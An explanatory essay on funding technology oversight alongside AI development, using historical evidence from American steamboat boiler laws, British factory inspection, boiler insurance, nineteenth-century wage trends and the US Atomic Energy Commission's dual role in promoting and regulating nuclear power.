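# Funding governance alongside AI development: evidence from past technologies

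## What does it mean to fund governance alongside a technology?

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. The public bodies that test the resulting models, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, have very small budgets by comparison. Several current proposals would narrow this gap through joint investment, which means funding a technology's governance at the same time as its development and in some proportion to development spending.

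Governments and firms have also had to pay for the oversight of other technologies, including steam boilers, factories, nuclear reactors, aircraft, genetic research, nanotechnology and medicines. They did so at different stages and with money from different sources. Their experience can be used to examine whether early funding helps, as long as it is clear what the money should pay for and how to tell whether it worked.

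### Governance capacity

Funding governance alongside a technology means funding governance capacity, which is the staff, knowledge, money, information and legal powers a society can use to oversee the technology. These serve different purposes, and a surplus of one rarely makes up for a lack of another.

Governance first needs trained people, who can be scarce. According to Bengio and colleagues, some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research at all. Governance also needs technical knowledge that sometimes nobody has. Researchers cannot yet reliably explain why an AI model produces a particular output, and tests before release poorly predict how a model will behave in use. Hiring more examiners does not fill these gaps, though research might in time.

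Access to information differs from both because the facts exist but the firm holds them. AI developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Even a regulator with excellent staff can therefore have nothing to examine. Money pays for the rest, and the amount needed depends on the technology. Developing a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so hardly any outside scientists can afford to repeat the work to check it. Finally, legal power is the right to enter a site, demand documents, refuse a licence, stop a sale or impose a fine.

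*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article mainly about environmental and safety hazards, uses a similar breakdown. It separates knowledge of a risk from the capability to intervene, and divides that capability into technical competency, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Political support is hard to include in a funding proposal because money can't buy it directly, yet it often determines whether a legislature grants the legal powers needed to use the other parts.

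### Governance lag

Capacity also has to arrive in time. Governance lag is the delay between when a technology's harms or risks appear and when an institution can act on them. Writers on technology have given three main explanations for this lag, which differ on whether money could shorten it.

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that material things, such as machines and factories, usually change before the laws, customs and institutions by which people adjust to them. He called this delay cultural lag. His main example was workplace accidents in the United States. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue and prove that the employer had been negligent, which suited an age of hand tools and few injuries. Machinery then multiplied the injuries, while from about 1840 the courts accepted new defences for employers, who could escape liability, for instance, by showing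 that a fellow worker had caused the accident.

By 1870 about 3.5 million men worked in American industry, transport and trade. Ogburn estimated 3,500 deaths a year among them, based on a later fatality rate of about one per thousand. He thought this was enough to justify laws that compensate the injured without a lawsuit. No state had a general law of this kind in force before 1910, but forty did by 1920, and Ogburn estimated that the laws came about half a century late. Ignorance of the remedy does not explain the delay, since Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884. The causes he listed included the difficulty of raising the money, state legislatures that met only every two years, and the fact that the group that needs a reform is often not the group that must pay for it. On his account, then, funding was one of several causes of delay, and a larger budget for inspectors would not have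 removed some of the others.

*Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts that critics attacked the concept as subjective, and the accident example illustrates their objection. The end of the lag is easy to date to within a few years, but its beginning depends on a judgement about when the law ought to have changed. Ogburn had to place that moment between 1850 and 1870 without any count of early industrial accidents. Every claim that oversight of a technology came a certain number of years late depends on a similar judgement.

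In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a different difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma. In a technology's early stages, when control is still possible, too little is known about its harms to justify control. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*), because firms, customers and whole systems of infrastructure depend on the technology as it stands. Ogburn's institutions are slow to act, but this dilemma would hold back even quick and willing ones.

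Joint investment tries to ease both sides of this problem. Funding research on effects during development might produce evidence sooner, and a competent body that already exists could act on it before the technology becomes hard to change. The risk is that early money goes to the wrong questions. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which policymakers may entrench ineffective measures by acting early or leave society exposed by waiting.

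Collingridge put little faith in forecasting. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite his dilemma but neglect his answer to it, which was to prefer technologies and decisions that are easy to correct. He favoured many small units over a few large ones, short lead times, low fixed costs and keeping alternatives available. His examples of inflexible technologies included nuclear power, high-rise system-built housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. If he was right, choosing a more flexible technology early on may achieve more than a well-funded regulator of a rigid one. Genus and Stirling also note that he never explains how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how to give them real influence over such choices.

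The dilemma is also less severe than its bare statement suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine still burns fuel, for example, and chemists know what the exhaust does before the first engine leaves the factory. Complex systems that fail rarely but catastrophically, such as airliners and reactors, are harder to analyse in advance, but competent organisations run them at a limited number of sites or to highly standardised designs, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. According to the article, control is most difficult when the mechanism of harm is new, when the risk depends heavily on how people respond to the technology, or when the capability is diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI seems to meet all three conditions.

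Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) give the third explanation, the pacing problem, in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. They argue that science and technology have accelerated greatly in recent decades, while legal and ethical oversight has become slower. Ogburn's explanation required only that laws stay unchanged for a while. If lawmaking has also slowed, lags should tend to lengthen from one technology to the next, which can be tested against the historical record.

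Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve from month to month, whereas major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Some rules, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, so the threshold is a weaker guide to what the model can do. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, but after an amendment of July 2026 its main requirements for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

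All three explanations treat the lag as a single stretch of time. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, breaks it up. Liu's subject is embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that combine AI with sensing and movement, but the division is useful well beyond it:

- Observational lag is the time until a technology's deployment and its effects become reliably visible.
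- Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response.
- Distributive lag runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support for the people affected.

Liu counts an action as a response only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded scheme or delivers material help. A public statement or preliminary consultation does not end the measured lag. A regulator that reacts promptly to everything it sees still lags badly if firms report only a small share of their deployments. Employment statistics can also miss changes in work and hours, as when warehouse robots take over the carrying while people in the same jobs go on picking and packing. Liu proposes these measures but has not tried them on data, and says that the lags need not occur in sequence.

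Ogburn's example of workplace accidents fits this division well. Nobody counted the early injuries, and the states legislated decades after injuries had become common. Compensation under the old liability law was also slow. A survey in Illinois found that only 53 per cent of the injured workers who received compensation had it within two years. Funding would have affected each delay differently. Counting accidents costs little, passing a law depends more on votes than on money, and supporting the injured costs far more than any inspectorate.

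### Who pays

Societies have paid for governance capacity in five main ways.

| Form | Who pays | What sets the amount |
|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Taxpayers at large | The legislature, usually in a yearly budget |
| Set-aside | Whoever funds the research, often the taxpayer | A rule that reserves a fixed share of the research budget for studying or managing its consequences |
| User fee | The regulated firms, under a legal duty | A charge for each application, licence or inspection, or a yearly levy |
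| Industry-funded body | Member firms | Dues that the members agree among themselves |
| Insurance | Firms that buy cover | The insurer's estimate of likely losses, which also gives it a reason to inspect |

The forms differ in how closely they tie funding for oversight to the technology's growth. A set-aside rises automatically with the research budget it is taken from, but not with research funded elsewhere. The Human Genome Project in the United States used a share of its budget to fund ELSI, its programme on ethical, legal and social implications. Where private firms do most of the spending, as they now do in AI, there is no public research budget of matching size to take a share from. User fees rise with the number of applications, but they require a law that makes firms apply. Insurance premiums rise with expected losses if insurers can estimate them. Tax money has no built-in tie to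 the technology, though a legislature can provide it before there is an industry to charge.

The source of the money may also affect what the experts find. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge worried that interests with more money have more expertise at their command, and that a few experts can come to dominate a field. His example was lead in the environment, where the findings of the leading authority of the 1930s established a wrong threshold for safe exposure. With user fees and industry-funded bodies, the same worry is about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees rather than the public.

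Some of what is called governance funding pays for things other than oversight. Liu proposes funds for wage insurance, retraining and local support, financed by employers' contributions or a charge on deployment. These funds would shorten the distributive lag but would not give the regulator more money.

### From money to less harm

Whoever pays for governance, the funding reduces harm only if several steps follow. The money has to pay for staff and knowledge. The staff then need legal power to act on what they know when a firm is unwilling to cooperate. Their use of that power has to change what firms do, and specifically the conduct that was causing the harm.

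Funding a regulator doesn't guarantee that it will have the expertise it needs. Suppose firms in a small country start selling a new battery-powered crane, and several building workers die in the first year. Parliament votes ten million a year for a crane inspectorate. But crane makers pay engineers twice the civil-service rate, so half the inspectorate's posts stay empty and the people who join know only diesel cranes.

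Suppose instead that the inspectorate hires good engineers who find a fault in the brake. If the law lets them publish advice but not stop sales, they will report the fault and the cranes will stay in use. Suppose Parliament then gives the inspectorate the power to fine the makers. If the fine is less than a better brake costs, the makers will pay it and change nothing.

If the fine is raised, every crane gets the better brake. But deaths may continue at the old rate, because most happened when overloaded cranes tipped over, and no brake prevents that.

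A budget figure is therefore evidence only about the start of the chain. A count of inspections or fines is evidence about a later step, but still not about harm. Even a fall in deaths or accidents may have causes other than governance. Ogburn cited a group of iron and steel plants, about a quarter of the American industry, where the frequency of accidents fell by roughly half between 1912 and 1917, as the compensation laws were spreading. He thought the laws had helped by making accidents expensive, but he granted that employers also had their own reason to prevent accidents, since an injury often meant losing a good worker.

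## How long did oversight of steam power and factories take, and what did the delay cost?

Boiler explosions on steamboats led the United States to pass its first federal safety law in 1838. Child labour in textile mills led Britain to create its first paid factory inspectors in 1833. In both countries, a weak law came many years before a stronger one. Comparing the years under each law gives some idea of how much paid inspectors helped and how much harm the delay caused.

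### Boiler explosions on American rivers

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the first deadly boiler explosion happened in 1816 aboard the *Washington*, during a trial run near Marietta, Ohio. Many more followed, most at or near a dock.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) explain in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* why steamboat boilers exploded. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the engine's main shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning during stops because raising steam again took time. The water level then fell, the fire heated the exposed metal, and the weakened boiler could burst. Boatmen knew from experience that explosions went with low water, but they misunderstood the cause. One popular theory was that the water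 broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded.

Congress took up the problem after individual disasters. After an explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people in 1824, a bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers failed. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis, killing about 60 people, and the House of Representatives told the Treasury Secretary to investigate. He gave money to the Franklin Institute of Philadelphia, a young society for the mechanical arts and applied science. Historians regard this as the first federal grant for scientific research.

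Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, ran experiments that included blowing up test boilers in a quarry. They found that water did not decompose inside a boiler, and that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. They also found that the more water they injected into a boiler full of hot, dry steam, the further the pressure dropped, whereas many engineers believed that injecting water set off a violent surge of vapour.

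By 1836 the government had paid for sound knowledge about boiler explosions, but few of the people running boilers received it. The Institute printed only 500 copies of the report, besides instalments in its own journal, and members of Congress were still confused about the causes of explosions a decade later. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in his own report, which had a print run of 10,000. A larger first printing might have shortened this thirteen-year delay at very little cost.

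### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Congress passed the first steamboat Act within three months. The Act told local federal judges to appoint inspectors and excluded anyone with an interest in making steam engines. Inspectors had to examine each boiler twice a year, but the Act gave them no criteria for doing so. The boat's owner paid the inspector five dollars for each inspection, which was the inspector's only income from the job.

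This was a particularly bad kind of user fee, because an inspector who failed boats could expect less work. Langlois and colleagues describe the inspections as often perfunctory when not fraudulent. Even an honest inspection revealed little without a hydrostatic test, in which the inspector fills the boiler with water under pressure to see whether it holds. The Act also made an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence in court, but few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. The Act didn't do enough about fire either. In January 1840 the *Lexington* burned on its way from New York to Connecticut, and the New England Historical Society reports that only four of the 143 people aboard survived.

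The Act of 1852 shifted the cost of inspection to the federal government and changed who inspected and what they checked. According to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, the President appointed nine supervising inspectors, with local inspectors of hulls and boilers under them. Inspectors had to test every boiler hydrostatically once a year at one and a half times its working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. They could order changes at any time, and they licensed engineers and pilots. Boats needed an adequate water supply to the boilers and a safety valve in a locked case to prevent tampering. A passenger steamer that did not meet the Act's terms could not get its papers.

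East-coast owners tended to resist these measures, but western owners wanted the government to take over the cost of inspection, and many businessmen wanted it to license engineers. Owners also got the rule about negligence removed. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes a dispute within the new service, in which practical engineers fought a safety device that the Treasury Department had introduced.

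### Deaths before and after each Act

Langlois and colleagues give yearly accident rates, counting only boiler explosions, for the western rivers (the Mississippi and its tributaries). The approximate totals below are based on those rates and their traffic figures. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per million person-miles |
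|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838, up to the first Act | 90 | 940 | 0.26 |
| 1839–1852, under the Act of 1838 | 150 | 1,560 | 0.09 |
| 1853–1860, under the Act of 1852 | 47 | 580 | 0.03 |

Travel on the western rivers more than tripled between 1838 and 1852, while the weak first Act was the only one in force. Because traffic grew so fast, more people died each year after the Act than before it, even though travel became safer per mile. This growth counts against the argument in Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* that technology used to evolve slowly enough for regulation to catch up.

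Historians disagree about how much credit the laws deserve. In "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), John Burke described the failure of an unregulated system. As deaths mounted, the public protested, scientists and engineers joined in, and Congress stopped believing that owners' self-interest would protect passengers. Langlois and colleagues accept much of Burke's account of how opinion changed but deny that the unregulated system was failing. Explosions per person-mile had been falling since the 1820s, long before any effective inspection. Boilermakers learned their trade, owners replaced cast iron with wrought iron, and more boats had a separate pump that kept feeding water to the boilers at the dock. Ownership also became more concentrated, which gave each owner more reason to supervise the crew.

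To separate the effect of the laws from this trend, they ran a regression, a statistical method for estimating the effect of several factors at once. It related the accident rate to the passage of time, the age of the fleet, how crowded the boats were, and whether each Act was in force. The Act of 1838 had no measurable effect, but after the Act of 1852 the explosion rate was about 65 per cent lower than the other factors predicted. To check this result, they tested other dates for the drop. A drop in 1848 or 1850 was not statistically significant, and one in 1854 or 1856 fitted the data less well.

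This is fairly good evidence that the second Act helped, though it rests on only 36 yearly observations from one river system. The authors acknowledge that something else may have changed at about the same time. For example, glass water gauges became practical around 1850. But the Act required steam gauges and an adequate water supply, so it caused part of the improvement in equipment.

Langlois and colleagues also suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal inspection, but their own results give this little support. If the 10,000 copies from 1849 had made a sharp difference, the results should show a break around 1850, and they don't. Knowledge may have spread too gradually to cause such a break.

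They also projected the old trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the Act. The projected explosion rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. By these estimates, the Act brought forward an improvement that would have come later anyway, and prevented about 80 explosions in eight years. At the usual toll of ten to twelve deaths per explosion, that saved between 800 and 1,000 lives.

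A similar calculation gives a rough death toll for the delay. If a law like the 1852 Act had cut explosions by the same 65 per cent from 1839 onwards, about 1,000 of the 1,560 people who died under the weaker Act would have lived. The true figure is probably lower, because inspectors in 1839 could not have required equipment that hardly existed yet.

Contemporary claims for the law were less careful. In Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, one of its promoters wrote that no passenger had died on the Mississippi system in the first seven months of 1853. That year was exceptionally safe, with about 10 deaths from explosions, but the next year had about 114. More recently, the legal historian Jerry Mashaw judged that the inspectors "almost certainly" reduced accidents and deaths, though a reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books doubted it. The regression supports Mashaw on boiler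 explosions, but these were only one danger. In figures printed in Scientific American, an inspector reported 474 deaths from all causes in 1860. Collisions caused 308 of them, nearly all in the loss of the *Lady Elgin* on Lake Michigan.

The worst explosion came after the reform, in April 1865, when the *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi near Memphis. It was carrying several times its legal number of passengers, most of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prison camps. The explosion killed well over a thousand people, more than all the explosions on the western rivers between 1853 and 1860 combined. Western Trips (2011) treats the disaster as proof that inspection was still inadequate. A yearly boiler test could not stop the army from overloading a boat between tests. In 1871 a further Act gave the Steamboat Inspection Service a more formal structure and a set of safety codes.

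### Factory inspectors in Britain

Parliament passed its first laws on children in cotton mills in 1802 and 1819. Neither law funded inspectors, and enforcement fell to local magistrates and volunteers. According to the economic historian Carolyn Tuttle, many factory owners said they needed child workers to keep production running smoothly and their goods competitive. The Act of 1833 restricted child labour in most textile mills and provided for four paid inspectors for the whole country.

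Four inspectors were very few for the number of mills. A survey of 1835 covered 982 mills in England and Scotland, or about 245 for each inspector, even if there were no other mills. An inspector who went to one every working day would have needed about ten months to visit all 245 once. Nardinelli (1980), in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, notes that the inspectors began to enforce the Act only after the factory census of 1835. Britain thus had laws against some forms of child labour in mills for more than thirty years before any paid official enforced them.

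Nardinelli argued that children were leaving the mills regardless of the Factory Acts, which traditional histories credit with driving them out. In his account, new machinery reduced employers' demand for child workers, and fewer parents sent their children to work as family incomes rose. Free-market writers still repeat his conclusion, for example in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023).

His evidence includes an estimate that in 1835 children made up about 21 per cent of the workers in water-powered mills and at most 14 per cent in steam-powered ones, so the change from water to steam would have lowered their share without any law. Earlier figures also show a fall. In a 1788 survey of 143 water mills, two-thirds of the workers on powered machinery were classed as children. In the 1835 survey, only 43 per cent of all workers were under eighteen. The two surveys may have used different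 age limits for children, but the whole fall came before the inspectors began their work.

Prosecutions and fines cannot establish whether inspection reduced child labour. A mill owner might employ fewer children to escape a fine or because a new machine needed fewer of them, and in both cases the inspector would find fewer offences to prosecute. Modern experiments avoid this problem by randomly selecting which firms to inspect, but nobody did that in 1833.

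Humphries (2000), in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, objected that Nardinelli's excuse for child labour follows from the economic theory he applied. She doubted that a model of free individual choice describes how small children came to work in the mills. *Child labour and industrialization* (You, 2025) uses factory records and the 1851 census, and finds that neither new technology nor the early Factory Acts reduced children's factory employment quickly or effectively. Children remained valuable to employers until at least the middle of the century. This is evidence against the traditional histories as much as against Nardinelli. It is also compatible with his falling percentages, since a smaller share of a much larger workforce can be just as many children.

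The law clearly changed behaviour in one case, though not in the way Parliament wanted. An Act of 1874 raised the ages for child workers from 8–12 to 10–13 but exempted children who started before 1875. Nardinelli reports that child employment rose sharply in 1874 because many children went to work early to qualify for the exemption.

The early inspectors probably did more to inform Parliament than to reduce child labour. They sent it regular reports, which Nardinelli's estimates draw on. Before 1833 Britain had no permanent staff to find out who worked in the mills. Appointing four inspectors shortened what Liu calls the observational lag, even if the institutional lag went on for decades.

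### Insurers who inspected

The American Act of 1852 applied to passenger steamers and did not cover boilers on land. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, provided private oversight of land boilers by selling insurance against explosions and sending its own inspectors to examine the boilers it insured.

Under the Act of 1838, an inspector lived on five-dollar fees from boat owners and lost nothing if a boiler he had passed blew up, whereas an insurer had to pay for the damage if its inspector overlooked a crack. Insurers could also refuse cover, charge more for a badly kept boiler or demand repairs first, all without an Act of Parliament or Congress. They inspected boilers at many firms, so they could learn from each failure. In the forum thread *Steamboat Act of 1838 and 1852*, a reader of one insurer's house magazine, *The Locomotive*, recalls that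 a century's worth of issues contained inspection statistics, technical advice and accounts of explosions.

This kind of insurance covers only the firms that choose to buy it, and the owner of a dangerous boiler may prefer to save the premium. It also guards only against the losses that the policy covers. Under the liability law that Ogburn described, a worker's death might cost the owner and the insurer much less than a wrecked building.

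How much the insurers reduced explosions is uncertain. History Skills' *The dangers and disasters of early steam technology* reports more than 1,200 boiler explosions in the United States between 1880 and 1890, well after boiler insurance was on sale. That total does not separate insured boilers from uninsured ones, so it cannot show whether insured boilers exploded less often. Insurance did help industry grow. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, give the example of British fire insurers, who supported the expansion of industrial firms and developed into a modern industry alongside them.

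The evidence is somewhat firmer for a later public inspectorate, the federal bureau that inspected American steam locomotives from 1912. The bureau claimed credit for improvements in safety, and Aldrich (2007), in *Running Out of Steam*, concluded that its work did sharply reduce locomotive defects through the 1920s.

### Engels' pause

Inspectors and insurers dealt with burst boilers and under-age workers, but had no influence on how much of the gain from machinery reached workers as pay. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) takes its title from Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in 1845. Allen uses the term for the decades when British output per worker grew but wages hardly did. By his figures, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage (what a wage can buy) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker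 rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

Allen explains both the pause and its end with a model of economic growth. New techniques made each worker more productive, but using them required more machines, buildings and urban housing. Employers could not easily substitute labour for this capital, so capital became scarce and its owners earned more. The profit rate rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, while workers on average saved nothing, so higher profits increased investment. Investment grew from about 6 per cent of national output in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s and 1840s. Once the stock of capital caught up with the new techniques, wages rose along with output.

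Factory laws and trade unions play no part in this account. Allen also considered the repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept food prices high until 1846, and the later arrival of cheap American grain. He judged both to be secondary because his model reproduces the timing of the change without them.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the size of the pause and what it meant. Using Allen's method, he recalculated the rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 as 39 per cent instead of 46. The 12 per cent figure for wage growth is Charles Feinstein's estimate, which rises to 18 per cent with Allen's price index. Wage growth is much higher in two other series, at 35 and 46.5 per cent. If the highest figure were right, wages would have grown faster than output per worker and there would have been no pause, but neither Allen nor Crafts finds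 that series convincing.

Crafts's preferred figures show that output per worker rose 43.9 per cent and real wages 27.1 per cent between 1770 and 1840. From 1780, the same series show rises of about 38 and 21 per cent, so workers' living standards still lagged well behind output.

The larger disagreement is over who gained. In Allen's data, labour's share of national income fell from about 56 per cent in 1770 to 44 per cent in 1860. Crafts finds hardly any change, from 61 to 60 per cent. He compares wages with the fast-falling prices of what the country produced, such as cotton cloth, whereas Allen had to use the prices of what workers bought. Crafts's figures also show profits taking a larger share, but the increase came from landowners' share. Most other estimates are closer to his than to Allen's. This weakens Allen's explanation, because his model was built to reproduce a shift from wages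 to profits that may not have happened.

If Crafts is right, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, yet steam added only about 0.02 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, compared with 0.41 between 1850 and 1870. *When Did Growth Begin?* offers a third explanation, in which rapid population growth held wages down. Allen's model partly supports this, since the pause disappears when the population is held constant. But the population kept growing just as fast after 1860, and wages still rose.

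Later technology and capital accumulation are therefore more likely than new institutions to have ended the pause. A model that leaves out institutions cannot be used to prove that they had no effect, but the early Factory Acts were too narrow to have moved the national average much. They applied mainly to young workers in textile mills, and even in 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 per cent of British workers.

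National averages also obscure the losses of the workers who were hurt most. Handloom weavers prospered at first because spinning machines supplied them with cheap yarn, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805. After the power loom arrived, their pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Most of them worked at home, where the Factory Acts did not apply.

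## What happened when one agency both promoted nuclear power and policed it?

Steamboats ran on American rivers for three decades before Congress passed a safety law. With nuclear power, Congress appointed the regulator before any private company owned a reactor, and funded it from the same budget as the research. From 1954 to 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a dual mandate to promote the nuclear industry and regulate it, which made it the most literal form of joint investment.

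### Three jobs in one agency

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology and allowed no commercial use. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to private firms. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes this change mostly to fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian reactors. The AEC now had to continue making weapons, encourage a commercial nuclear industry, and protect the public from that industry's hazards.

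The AEC had strong legal powers over private reactors from the start. A utility needed a construction permit to build a plant and then an operating licence to run it. AEC staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed each application, and the AEC's commissioners made the decision. They could grant a construction permit while safety questions were still open, if they had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not put the public at undue risk.

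The commissioners were also under pressure to get reactors built. Congress supervised them through a single Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose leading members wanted faster development. By the early 1960s this committee authorised the AEC's whole budget, as Walker recounts in *Containing the Atom*. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, warned that "unnecessary regulation" could kill nuclear power at birth.

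An early test of this dual role came in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's outside experts privately advised that there was too little information to be confident the public would be safe. During the review, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House committee that he would attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners then approved a "conditional" permit by three votes to one. They refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. The reactor partially melted down in 1966, but nobody was harmed.

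The dispute led the Joint Committee's staff to consider whether promotion and regulation belonged in separate agencies. They advised against a split, mainly because a purely regulatory body would have trouble recruiting qualified people. This was a serious argument, since nearly everyone who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its contractors, and engineers had more reason to join an agency that built things.

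### The accident study and the liability cap

Utilities were unwilling to run reactors without insurance. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other American industry could buy, but an accident might cost much more. In March 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, Brookhaven National Laboratory's estimate of the damage an accident could do. In the worst case the researchers considered, an accident about 30 miles from a large city would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. They thought such an accident very unlikely, but had almost no operating record from which to calculate the odds.

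That summer Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which committed the government to cover up to a further $500 million per accident. According to Walker and Wellock, Senator Clinton Anderson chose the figure rather arbitrarily because he did not want to give the industry a blank cheque. The total of $560 million was 8 per cent of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case. The act also capped liability at that total, so if losses exceeded it, victims would depend on Congress to vote more money.

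The Act met what executives described as a condition of going ahead. General Electric had told Congress that without it the company would stop work on a reactor already under construction. But the Act also weakened a private source of oversight. Nineteenth-century boiler insurers inspected carefully because they paid for explosions. Nuclear insurers had less reason to do so, because their losses were limited to $60 million and the owner's liability was capped.

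Anderson also used the bill to improve regulation. He attached amendments that gave the outside experts a permanent legal role, made their reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on each reactor. The AEC disliked all three, but accepted them because it wanted the insurance. Brookhaven revised its accident estimates in 1964–65 for the larger reactors that companies were then designing, and the results were worse. The AEC did not release them until 1973.

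### More reactors than reviewers

Until the mid-1960s the regulatory staff had few reactors to review. Then, to create a market, General Electric and Westinghouse began selling complete plants at fixed prices, losing hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new plants had a capacity of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, but operators had experience only with units of about 200 megawatts or less.

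Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent and its caseload by about 600 per cent, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. One utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. The shortage of reviewers hurt the industry as well as the public, because it delayed plants without improving the reviews.

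*Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (Senate Committee on Government Operations, 1974) gives yearly figures from 1969 for the AEC's spending on civilian reactors. The development column below is the committee's combined total minus spending on regulation.

| Fiscal year | Reactor development ($ million) | Regulation ($ million) | Regulation as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 230 | 9 | 3.8% |
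| 1970 | 217 | 12 | 5.2% |
| 1971 | 216 | 16 | 6.9% |
| 1972 | 260 | 27 | 9.4% |
| 1973 | 290 | 45 | 13.4% |
| 1974 | 332 | 54 | 14.0% |
| 1975 (proposed) | 438 | 68 | 13.4% |

The AEC's spending on regulation grew sixfold between 1969 and 1974, but most of the growth came after 1971, when a backlog of applications had already built up. The number of plants operating, under construction or planned rose from 104 to 247 over the same period. Regulatory spending per plant rose from about $90,000 to about $220,000, not adjusted for inflation.

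A fee on each reactor application would have tracked the regulators' workload more closely than a set-aside from the AEC's research budget. Utilities were by then paying for the reactors, so the AEC's development budget fell slightly between 1969 and 1971, while its reviewers were still working through the boom in applications. A 10 per cent set-aside would have given the regulators more money in 1969, but the amount would have shrunk over the next two years.

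In 1974 the AEC's regulatory division had 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 staff, or 19 per cent. That share overstates the division's strength, because about 85,000 contractors' employees also worked in the AEC's laboratories, weapons plants and other installations. The division had one laboratory of its own. The Senate committee called the division "weak and undernourished" compared with the development side.

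### The emergency-cooling hearings

Larger reactors also raised a new safety problem. A reactor core keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and melts if it loses its cooling water. Engineers had relied on the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactive material if the core melted. In 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged that in a large plant the molten core might break through the containment building. Public safety now depended mainly on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water, and nobody had tested one under realistic conditions.

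The AEC had been planning a test reactor for this purpose since the early 1960s, but weak management, a change of design and reduced funding delayed it. Walker and Wellock report that the AEC moved money from this and other safety research to the fast breeder programme, over the objections of its own regulatory staff. This was a direct result of the dual mandate, because the officials who controlled the safety research budget also had to fund the reactor they favoured.

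In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small-scale tests with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. When they let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water, steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that real emergency cooling systems would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the calculations behind every licence.

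The AEC tried to keep the tests from the public and even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971, before its task force had finished studying the problem, the AEC issued interim rules that limited how much heat a reactor could generate. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, called the rules vague. Some scientists in the AEC's own laboratories had similar doubts.

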